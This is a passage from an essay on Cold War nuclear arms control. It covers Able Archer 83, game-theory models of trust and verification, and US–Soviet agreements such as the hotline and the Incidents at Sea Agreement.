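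Critics thought this was wishful thinking. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) used the Soviet SS-19 missile as evidence. During SALT, the Americans had proposed a size limit to stop either side from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Soviet delegation refused, and the Americans announced the limit on their own. Two years later, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, which had over 60 percent more volume than the missile it replaced.

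The SS-19 is good evidence that the two governments had different ideas of restraint, but weaker evidence that Soviet leaders did not fear war, since a frightened government may also want bigger missiles. The general wording of the Basic Principles concealed such differences. For instance, Soviet leaders did not think that peaceful coexistence obliged them to stop arming revolutionary movements, while many Americans saw that support as the kind of advantage-seeking the Soviets had renounced.

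### Able Archer 83

By 1983 most of this understanding had broken down. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could hit Soviet territory from there within about ten minutes. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned Harriman four times about war through miscalculation, according to the American notes of their conversation.

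Able Archer was an annual exercise, held mostly in command posts, in which NATO, the American-led alliance, practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. The *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official documentary history, quotes a British report on that year's changes. NATO used new message formats and moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Shortly before, in a larger series of maneuvers, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

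Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. American intelligence later established that they had put parts of at least two air armies in East Germany and Poland on alert, carried nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them, and stopped all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November. They also flew more than 36 intelligence missions.

General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of part of this on 5 November. His account, which Foreign Relations of the United States printed in an appendix, describes an order to arm one squadron in every fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany, or at least 108 aircraft if all the regiments obeyed. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming device because its planes were out of balance, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never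 carried. When his commander asked whether to raise the alert level of American forces, Perroots advised him to wait. A month later he saw a report that the alert in Poland had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known.

### The 1990 review and its critics

Perroots kept pressing the matter until he retired in 1989, and his final memo led the independent President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 the board concluded that the exercise might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the exercise had worried Soviet forces, some of which seemed to be preparing to preempt or respond to a NATO attack. But it found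 the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge", because American intelligence had not seen the large-scale mobilization it would expect before a war.

The board was harsher about American analysts, who had stated flatly in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the board called it an "especially grave error" to assume that the Kremlin knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. The second part of mutual recognition was missing. American officials knew that they did not want war and took for granted that Moscow knew it too.

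*The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, draws on the archives of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders had no such fear. Much of the popular story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, who spied for Britain from inside the KGB, the Soviet security service. He described an urgent telegram to KGB stations during the exercise and a project called RYaN, which searched for signs of a Western nuclear attack. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that its planners did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. No copy of the telegram has turned up. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand, and their spy inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November. Danilevich, the general who described Brezhnev's trembling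 hand, remembered great tension in 1983 but denied that there was ever a war scare.

Some of these denials are weaker than they look. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, points out that Soviet officers did not know the exercise by the name Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember it, but he said that Autumn Forge, the series to which it belonged, was among the most dangerous exercises. In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) drew attention to a complaint published in a Soviet General Staff journal in February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from real preparations for an attack. The State Department's removal of the appendix with Perroots's memo from its official history prompted this release. When the memo first appeared, Miles (2021) replied with *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, in which he held to his original position.

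Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alerts, so doubts about his story don't weaken the evidence for them. Miles explains the alerts as the usual response to a big NATO exercise and as a precaution for the November holiday. He also dates their end to 9 November, just when the exercise's scenario turned to nuclear strikes, which would have been an odd time to end them if Moscow feared a real attack. According to the board, the alerts were over by 11 November. Most likely, some Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack that the political leaders did not expect. That would make 1983 less dangerous than the popular accounts suggest, though an American alert in response could still have frightened those commanders further.

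### How Reagan came to believe it

On 18 November 1983, the day he was briefed on the American war plan, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. The reason for the remark is unclear. The State Department's historians found no document showing that he knew of the Soviet alerts by then, although his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in 2009 that they had discussed the subject on a trip to Asia that month.

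He was still unsure the following spring. In March 1984 he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether it was "huffing and puffing" for propaganda. Jones notes that no record of the answer survives. On 14 June he wrote that the Soviets might be plotting against the United States, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He added that he wanted to explore this face to face.

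Five days later William Casey, the director of the CIA, gave Reagan a reason to take the Soviet fear seriously. Casey argued that a country that is only blustering tries not to disrupt its own affairs much, but the Soviet military had recently done things that were disruptive at home. It had delayed troop rotations, for example, and had not sent its trucks to help with the harvest. Reagan called the events "really scary". The CIA's Soviet specialists disagreed with Casey, and the next day they urged him to tell colleagues that they saw no fear in Moscow of an imminent war.

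McFarlane said in 1988 that none of this changed Reagan's policy. By his account, Reagan had always meant to build up American strength before negotiating, and thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending. *Article Review 1024* (Torigian, 2021) argues instead that the war scare mattered because Reagan believed in it, even if Miles is right that it never happened. The diaries support a position between these two. They show that Reagan already wanted to talk, and that the possibility that the Soviets were frightened gave him another reason to do so.

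### The Geneva statement of 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using the sentence since April 1982, when his administration was trying to calm the antinuclear movement, as Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Moscow could easily dismiss the statement as public relations. In March 1983, four days after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a new missile defense program, Andropov accused him of planning how to start a nuclear war "with the hope of winning it", according to a once-secret CIA history.

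A joint statement was harder to dismiss, because each leader had put his name to it in front of the other. Like the announcement to the two colleagues, it meant that neither government could claim not to have heard. The leaders also promised in it not to seek military superiority, but the statement limited no weapons, and Reagan went home still committed to SDI. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, repeated the sentence in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

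### Nuclear learning and expert communities

The political scientist Joseph Nye described these changes as learning in *Nuclear Learning and U.S.–Soviet Security Regimes* (1987). He distinguished simple learning, in which new information leads a government to change its methods, from complex learning, in which it also changes its goals. For example, a general might stop buying interceptors because they miss, which is simple learning, or decide that even good ones are unwise because they would frighten the enemy, which is complex learning. Nye found that the two countries had come to share more knowledge about the destructiveness of nuclear weapons and the need to control them than about what forces each should have.

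In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler argued that because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, leaders had to depend on theories about it, and a small group of American experts supplied them. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, meaning specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Schelling and his colleagues at universities and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, developed the theory of arms control. Some of them then advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and their ideas reached Moscow through Pugwash and similar meetings. Adler regarded the ABM Treaty as the main result.

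But the Soviet Union may have accepted the treaty for purely military reasons. According to Burr, CIA analysts observed in August 1970 that it had sharply cut its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors. The Senate had narrowly approved an American missile defense system the year before, and the United States was about to deploy MIRVs, which would further weaken the Soviet defense. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to trade its poor system for limits on a better American one, whatever it thought about stability.

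The Soviets may still have learned from Western scientists, who had been pointing out, among other things, how easily a defense could be overwhelmed. But the objection suggests that this was learning of Nye's simple kind. The General Staff was also still planning to win a nuclear war in the 1970s, which makes it hard to believe that the whole Soviet government had come to see vulnerability as desirable.

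The lesson did not last in Washington either. Miles records that in January 1985 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Secretary of State George Shultz that the threat from SDI was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". Soviet officials were now making much the same case against missile defense that McNamara had made to Kosygin. Reagan, who thought it better to save lives than to avenge them, favored missile defense, as Kosygin had.

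## Why a bargain can hold without trust

By the mid-1960s each superpower had reason to think that the other dreaded nuclear war. Both were still tempted to cheat, because a state that fears war may still want to be stronger than its enemy. No court or police force could make either side keep a treaty, so each had to find restraint worthwhile and expect its rival to do the same. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when that is possible.

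### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build more weapons. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the United States listed first.

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

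If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is therefore better for the United States either way, and the same is true for the Soviet Union. Both arm and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government can escape it alone, even if both understand it perfectly.

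Rival states usually face the same choice repeatedly, which makes restraint possible. Suppose each state holds back until it sees its rival arming, then arms in every later round. Call the payoff for arming alone T (temptation), the payoff when both hold back R (reward) and the payoff when both arm P (punishment). A state that cheats gets T once and P from then on. If both keep the bargain, each gets R in every round.

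The choice then depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff next year counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today. Keeping the bargain is worth R/(1−δ) in total, and cheating is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If leaders come to believe an arms race could end in nuclear war, P might drop to −5. The threshold would then fall to 2/10, or 0.2, so even a government that cares little about the future would hold back. Neither state trusts the other. Each assumes that its rival would cheat if cheating were to its advantage, and holds back because it expects retaliation.

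Lowering P can also change the game. In the table, a state that holds back alone gets 0. If an arms race is worth −5, that state would rather accept its rival's advantage than join the race, and the rival may count on this. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that when mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides, they are playing Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. With P at −5, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma only if holding back alone is even worse, say −6. Great fear of war therefore supports a bargain only if leaders fear being left behind even more. Otherwise it may invite the kind of pressure that Rusk warned about in 1963.

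Retaliation also requires each state to notice when the other cheats. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for reciprocity. Mistakes are especially damaging under the rule of arming forever after a single violation, because one false report ends the bargain for good. A milder rule, tit for tat, copies whatever the other side did in the previous round. Its punishment is lighter, so with the numbers in the table it requires more patience, a δ of at least two-thirds. Two states that follow it can also keep retaliating against each other long after the original mistake.

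### When fear turns the game into a stag hunt

Jervis contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, which he takes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so nobody wants to cheat the others, and a hunter leaves only because he suspects that someone else will.

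In some arms competitions, each state would rather hold back if the other does. Fear of an arms race isn't enough to produce that preference, because it lowers the payoff from mutual arming (P) but leaves the payoff from cheating (T) above the payoff from mutual restraint (R). Leaders must also think that getting ahead would be bad for them, which was McNamara's view of missile defenses. If T falls from 5 to 2 while R stays at 3, the temptation to cheat disappears. The two states then no longer need a threat of punishment, but each must be fairly confident that the other sees the payoffs the same way.

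Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, calculate how much suspicion such a peace can bear. In their model a state is either normal, with stag hunt preferences, or bad, in which case it always acts aggressively. Peace is worth 1 to a normal state and conflict is worth 0. It gets g, which is less than 1, if it acts aggressively while the other is peaceful, and loses l if the other does this to it. Peace is possible only if each side puts the chance that the other is bad at no more than

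(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

If g is 0.5 and l is 2, that limit is 20 percent. If the loss from being attacked first, l, is only 0.5, the limit rises to 50 percent. A country that can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate can wait to find out what an ambiguous move means. This is another reason to want survivable missiles on both sides.

Suspicion on one side can be enough to make both sides arm. Suppose everyone knows that the United States is normal, but the United States strongly suspects that the Soviet Union is bad. The United States arms out of suspicion, and even a normal Soviet Union arms because it expects this. Low suspicion doesn't guarantee peace either, because arming is still each side's best reply if it expects the other to arm.

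Having one side move first and the other respond can help, as when Kennedy made his 1963 promise on atmospheric tests. With g at 0.5 and l at 2, the state that moves first can tolerate a 33 percent chance that its rival is bad, instead of 20 percent. If the rival has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a peaceful move as hostile, the limit drops to about 26 percent. If misreadings are frequent enough, the advantage of moving first disappears.

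Misreadings do more lasting harm when neither side knows about them. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, two normal states eventually learn to live in peace if each can see when the other has misread its actions. A state that can't see this may mistake the other's reaction for unprovoked hostility, and the two can remain in conflict permanently.

Governments may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. He recommended building, even though he expected that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off.

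### Kydd on earning trust

A government often doesn't know whether its rival is playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This differs from confidence that a treaty will hold, since a state may keep a treaty only because it expects punishment for breaking it.

Promises do little to create trust, so a peaceful state needs a costly signal, an action that an aggressive state would be unwilling to copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such signals can work when trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Restraint exposes both kinds of state to exploitation, but only the aggressive state also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. Unilateral troop cuts, for example, are a greater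 sacrifice for a government planning an invasion than for one that is not.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a game with two rounds. The states first cooperate or defect over something small, see what the other did, and then choose again over something larger. If the first round matters too little, an aggressive state will cooperate in order to cheat later, and if it matters too much, even a peaceful state won't risk cooperating. At some level in between, only peaceful states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is peaceful.

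Kydd argued that such a middle range exists however mistrustful the two sides are at the start, but it can be very narrow. Under the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to explain the game, if each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, the signal works when the first round is worth between about two-thirds of the second and twice the second. If that chance is one in ten, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Governments are unlikely to judge the stakes that precisely.

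Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The program secretly gave each player peaceful or aggressive payoffs. As Kydd predicted, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. But when players knew that only a third of them were peaceful, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at those stakes. Initial mistrust mattered more than the theory predicts. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for heads of government, but it would be surprising if leaders, who have far more to lose, were much more willing to risk cooperating.

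Costly signals help only if the rival really is peaceful. If the rival would break an agreement as soon as it could profit, the bargain has to make it expect to lose more than it gains by cheating.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that because weapons are expensive, two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than an arms race. The fear of secret cheating, which states often cite, only partly explains why they don't reach one, because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors in.

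In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round they divide something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region. A can offer B a larger share in return for not arming, attack, or start an arms race. Arming in secret uses up some of B's resources and may not succeed. A would notice a success immediately but might not detect a failed attempt. Once A detects cheating, the deal ends and both sides get what they would have had without a deal.

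Without inspections, A depends on its own satellites, spies and listening posts. The deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next round compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds in one round | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be found |
| S | Joint gain from avoiding conflict or an arms race | 2 |
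| k | Cost to B of trying to arm for one round | 0.05 |
| G | What B gains if it succeeds, compared with the punishment | 8 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. B spends k on arming now for a chance λ of gaining G in the next round. The left-hand side is what B risks by arming. S is the most A can offer B for complying, because A would be better off without a deal if it gave up more. B loses this reward if its arming succeeds and becomes visible, with probability λ, or if it fails and A detects it, with probability τ(1 − λ).

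For example, a stream of payoffs worth 1 per round adds up to 20 when δ is 0.95. Suppose a breakdown of the deal would leave A with 15 and B with 3. The breakdown wastes 2 of the 20, so S is 2. If B managed to arm, it could demand 11, which is 8 more than the 3 it would get as punishment, so G is 8. B's temptation is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05, or 0.71. It risks 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2. The two are equal when τ is about 0.30, so A must detect at least 30 percent of failed attempts.

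The next table changes one number at a time. All the values are invented, so the direction of each change matters more than the percentages.

| Case | S | G | λ | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 0.1 | About 30% |
| Conflict or an arms race would waste more | 4 | 8 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| Successful cheating would gain more | 2 | 11 | 0.1 | About 47% |
| Secret arming works faster | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | About 72% |
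| Secret arming works faster still | 2 | 8 | 0.3 | Even certain detection is not enough |

B faces a 30 percent risk of being noticed in every round, so a state that kept trying without success would have only about a 17 percent chance of going unnoticed for five rounds.

Fear of escalation enters the model mainly through S. If both governments believe that competition could lead to nuclear war, avoiding that competition is worth more to them, and they can accept a deal with weaker monitoring. Doubling S cuts the detection they need by two-thirds. But a decisive new weapon would raise G and make the same deal harder to keep. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban. A few hidden bombs matter much less when both sides have a hundred than when the other side has none.

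Both superpowers could cheat. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in an online appendix and find that the joint gain must be large enough to reward both states at once. If the starting values apply to each state, each must detect about 72 percent of the other's failed attempts instead of 30 percent. If S is 4, which gives each state a gain of 2, the required detection rate returns to 30 percent.

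Coe and Vaynman conclude that with sufficient monitoring "there is no need for trust". The inequality does not require B to be honest or peaceful. Even if B wants to dominate A, it will comply because it expects to lose more by cheating.

They assume, however, that both states know all the numbers. In practice A has to guess how much B would gain by cheating (G). Monitoring can still replace trust, but a more suspicious government will guess higher and so need more monitoring. If G might be 11 rather than 8, A will insist on 47 percent detection, and if its satellites can manage only 35 percent, it will refuse a deal that B would have kept.

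### What inspectors might learn

If satellites and spies can't detect enough, B can open itself to inspection. This raises τ, but it may also help A in a war, because an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

An agreement with inspections must therefore meet a second condition. B has to be confident that A will not use what it has learned to attack or to build the right weapons against it, and A has to be confident that B will not suddenly expel the inspectors and start arming. Both will stay in the deal only if it is worth more than these two ways out put together:

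1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here W is what A would get from a conflict after inspecting B, N is what B would get once it had armed, and V is what B would get without a deal. With N at 11, V at 3 and the other values as before, the deal holds only if W is no more than about 16.25. A expected 15 from a conflict before the inspections, so the deal survives if inspections raise that figure slightly. If they would raise it to 17, B can't safely let the inspectors in.

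Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather fight. When this trade-off is too severe, no level of access meets both requirements, even if both governments would sincerely prefer a deal.

The risk that inspections will expose a country's secrets depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors need to visit only a small number of sites. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. To check a ban on building bombs, inspectors would have to see far more that has nothing to do with the ban. Inspections also threaten a secretive government more than an open one, because newspapers in the open country have already published much of what an inspector could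 learn.

A neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector's team was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq after 1991, the interwar naval treaties and several superpower negotiations, including SALT I and the INF Treaty.

### Testing the assumptions

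In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always make a deal if inspections gave away no other secrets, however tempting it was to cheat. They reason that with perfect monitoring, one state would see the other start to arm and respond just as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave the first state no worse off.

This works only if secret arming pays off gradually. Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short and that little can happen in any one of them. In effect, λ is the chance that B succeeds before A can react. The last row of the table above drops that assumption. At λ = 0.3, the deal fails even if A detects every attempt, because B is too likely to have finished by the time A reacts. The assumption was reasonable for Cold War missiles, because building and deploying enough of them to change the balance took years. It is much less safe for a weapon that a state could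 develop in secret and use soon afterwards.

The victim must also be able and willing to respond. Detecting a violation early is useless if the government then takes years to agree on a response, so λ should be higher in that case. Willingness is harder to judge. If leaders think that ending an agreement could lead to nuclear war, they may prefer to overlook a small violation, and a rival who expects this can commit several. Jervis thought the situation was safest when a state would suffer little from being cheated but a great deal if cooperation broke down. Large nuclear arsenals came close to this, because a few extra Soviet missiles could not take away the American ability to retaliate. The United States could therefore take its time and respond to a violation in proportion, without having to choose between war and surrender.

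In the basic model, A sometimes misses cheating but never has a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, though a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because a state might comply and still be punished. The superpowers could reduce this risk by asking each other for explanations before reacting.

The assumption that each state acts as one rational player is the hardest to accept. The people who would gain from cheating may not be the ones who would suffer from it. A defense minister with as much independence as Brezhnev's had, or the arms industry, could be strongly tempted to cheat even if the country as a whole stood to lose. Leaders also change, and as Jervis notes, no government can bind its successors. A president with two years left in office may give the distant future less weight than the country should.

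Coe and Vaynman regard domestic politics as secondary. They argue that hawks can block arms control because states refuse inspections intrusive enough to reassure the hawks. This explains only some of the opposition. Inspecting missile silos, for instance, could not have saved SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Bargaining over terms can also prevent a deal. In the model, it doesn't matter how the two sides share the gain, as long as there is enough of it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that in practice each side worries that looking eager will encourage the other to demand concessions elsewhere, so both may hold out for better terms. He also points out that the incentive to agree depends on how bad leaders believe a failure to agree would be. In his view, it took the Cuban missile crisis to make the danger of nuclear war vivid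 enough for serious negotiation, and the longer the world goes without another such crisis, the less leaders will think they have to gain from a deal.

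## Agreements to prevent accidents and misread crises

Coe and Vaynman's model concerns a state that would gain by arming in secret. After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments also worried about wars that neither side would gain from starting. One warship might ram another, a missile test might look like an attack, or an urgent message might arrive too late. Between 1963 and 1989, they signed agreements to make such accidents and misunderstandings less likely. These agreements did not limit weapons and required less trust than any of their other agreements.

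### The hotline

In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev often waited hours for each other's messages. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, sent his reports to Moscow by commercial telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes Dobrynin's recollection that the embassy could only pray the Western Union messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed a direct line earlier in 1962, but only as part of sweeping disarmament plans. In December the United States suggested setting one up separately. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, according to the official American history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963).

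The hotline carried only text, though films often show it as a red telephone. A telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with teleprinters at each end to type out incoming messages. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language and gave the other machines that could print it. Each also supplied the code tapes for reading its messages, so neither had to reveal the ciphers its forces used.

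Kosygin and Johnson first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and Kosygin wrote to Johnson about stopping the fighting. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft toward it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what the aircraft were doing. The official history gives the explanation of American fleet movements as its main example of the hotline's value.

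The two governments used the line again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 but revealed much less about those exchanges. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), presidents had released information only about the exchanges of 1967, and the line had rarely been used since. A short, urgent American message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating a Soviet message in Washington took about ten minutes. A 1971 agreement added satellite circuits, and a 1984 agreement added fax machines, which were faster than teleprinters and could send maps.

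### Rules for ships and aircraft

At sea, the danger came from how the two navies behaved. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet, which began to challenge the US Navy in the Atlantic, Pacific and Mediterranean. Crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and pretended to attack. In one case, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier.

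The United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the negotiations to a later event, the crash of a Soviet bomber on 25 May 1968. The bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The Soviet Union did not accept the proposal until November 1970, by which time its navy had many more ships to lose in a collision.

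The leaders of the U.S. and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before SALT I was signed. Naval officers had settled the terms in two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Ships had to keep clear of each other and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights on a ship's bridge. Spy ships could keep watching, but from a safe distance. In the first year, the navies also created a system of signals so that a ship could show, for example, that it was about to launch aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. At American insistence, the agreement set no rules for encounters between submarines.

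Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents with the Soviets fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. These figures depend on what counts as an incident. The naval historian David Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy, according to a review of his book in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. At 40 a year, the Soviet incidents alone would have reached 300 in less than eight years. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop in the first decade, so it is more certain that incidents fell than by how much.

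The American and Soviet navies met every year to review their complaints. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside Moscow, and the Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

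Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, it stopped, and American pilots changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. His praise is more convincing because he served in an administration that had little enthusiasm for détente.

The agreement was less effective when the two governments disagreed about what ships were entitled to do. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships off the coast of Crimea, where the United States was asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union considered closed to foreign warships.

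### October 1973

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement in Washington on 22 June 1973. They promised to avoid threats or force that might endanger peace, against each other or other countries, and to consult urgently if there was a risk of nuclear war. Unlike the naval agreement, it had no signals, no regular meetings and no precise list of forbidden acts.

Less than four months later, on 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier but did not warn Washington, and American critics regarded this silence as a breach of the agreement. Both superpowers then flew weapons to the countries they supported. But they also consulted each other, and Kissinger went to Moscow, where he and Brezhnev settled the terms of a ceasefire.

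The ceasefire broke down, and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not join him in sending troops, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. The letter came through Dobrynin rather than over the hotline. That night Kissinger and other senior officials, meeting without Nixon, raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, two steps above the ordinary peacetime alert level. They didn't tell Moscow, expecting the Soviets to notice. A reply in Nixon's name warned Brezhnev that acting alone would violate the June agreement. The crisis ended after Egypt dropped its request for Soviet and American troops and the United States pressed Israel to stop.

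The agreement gave Washington an argument against Moscow, but it prevented neither Brezhnev's threat nor the American alert. The naval rules worked better. Almost 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean during the war, and Pedrozo notes that they had no serious incidents, which he partly credits to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The captains also had strong reasons of their own to be careful.

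### Accident notices and the false alarms

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 came out of the SALT talks. Soviet negotiators had wanted restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and joint action if a third country attacked. The Americans preferred an exchange of notices, which made up most of the final agreement. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It also had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, if the event could lead to nuclear war. Each side had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

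In 1976 the two governments agreed on six coded messages for such emergencies, each made up of the word ATOM and a number. ATOM 222 meant that the sender's warning systems had detected unidentified objects and that the sender wanted an urgent explanation. Both governments already had the full text of each message, so nobody had to write or translate it during the emergency. The protocol appears to have remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

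American warning systems soon produced several alarms of the kind ATOM 222 described. On 3 October 1979 a false alarm led the Pentagon to wake Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and tell him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

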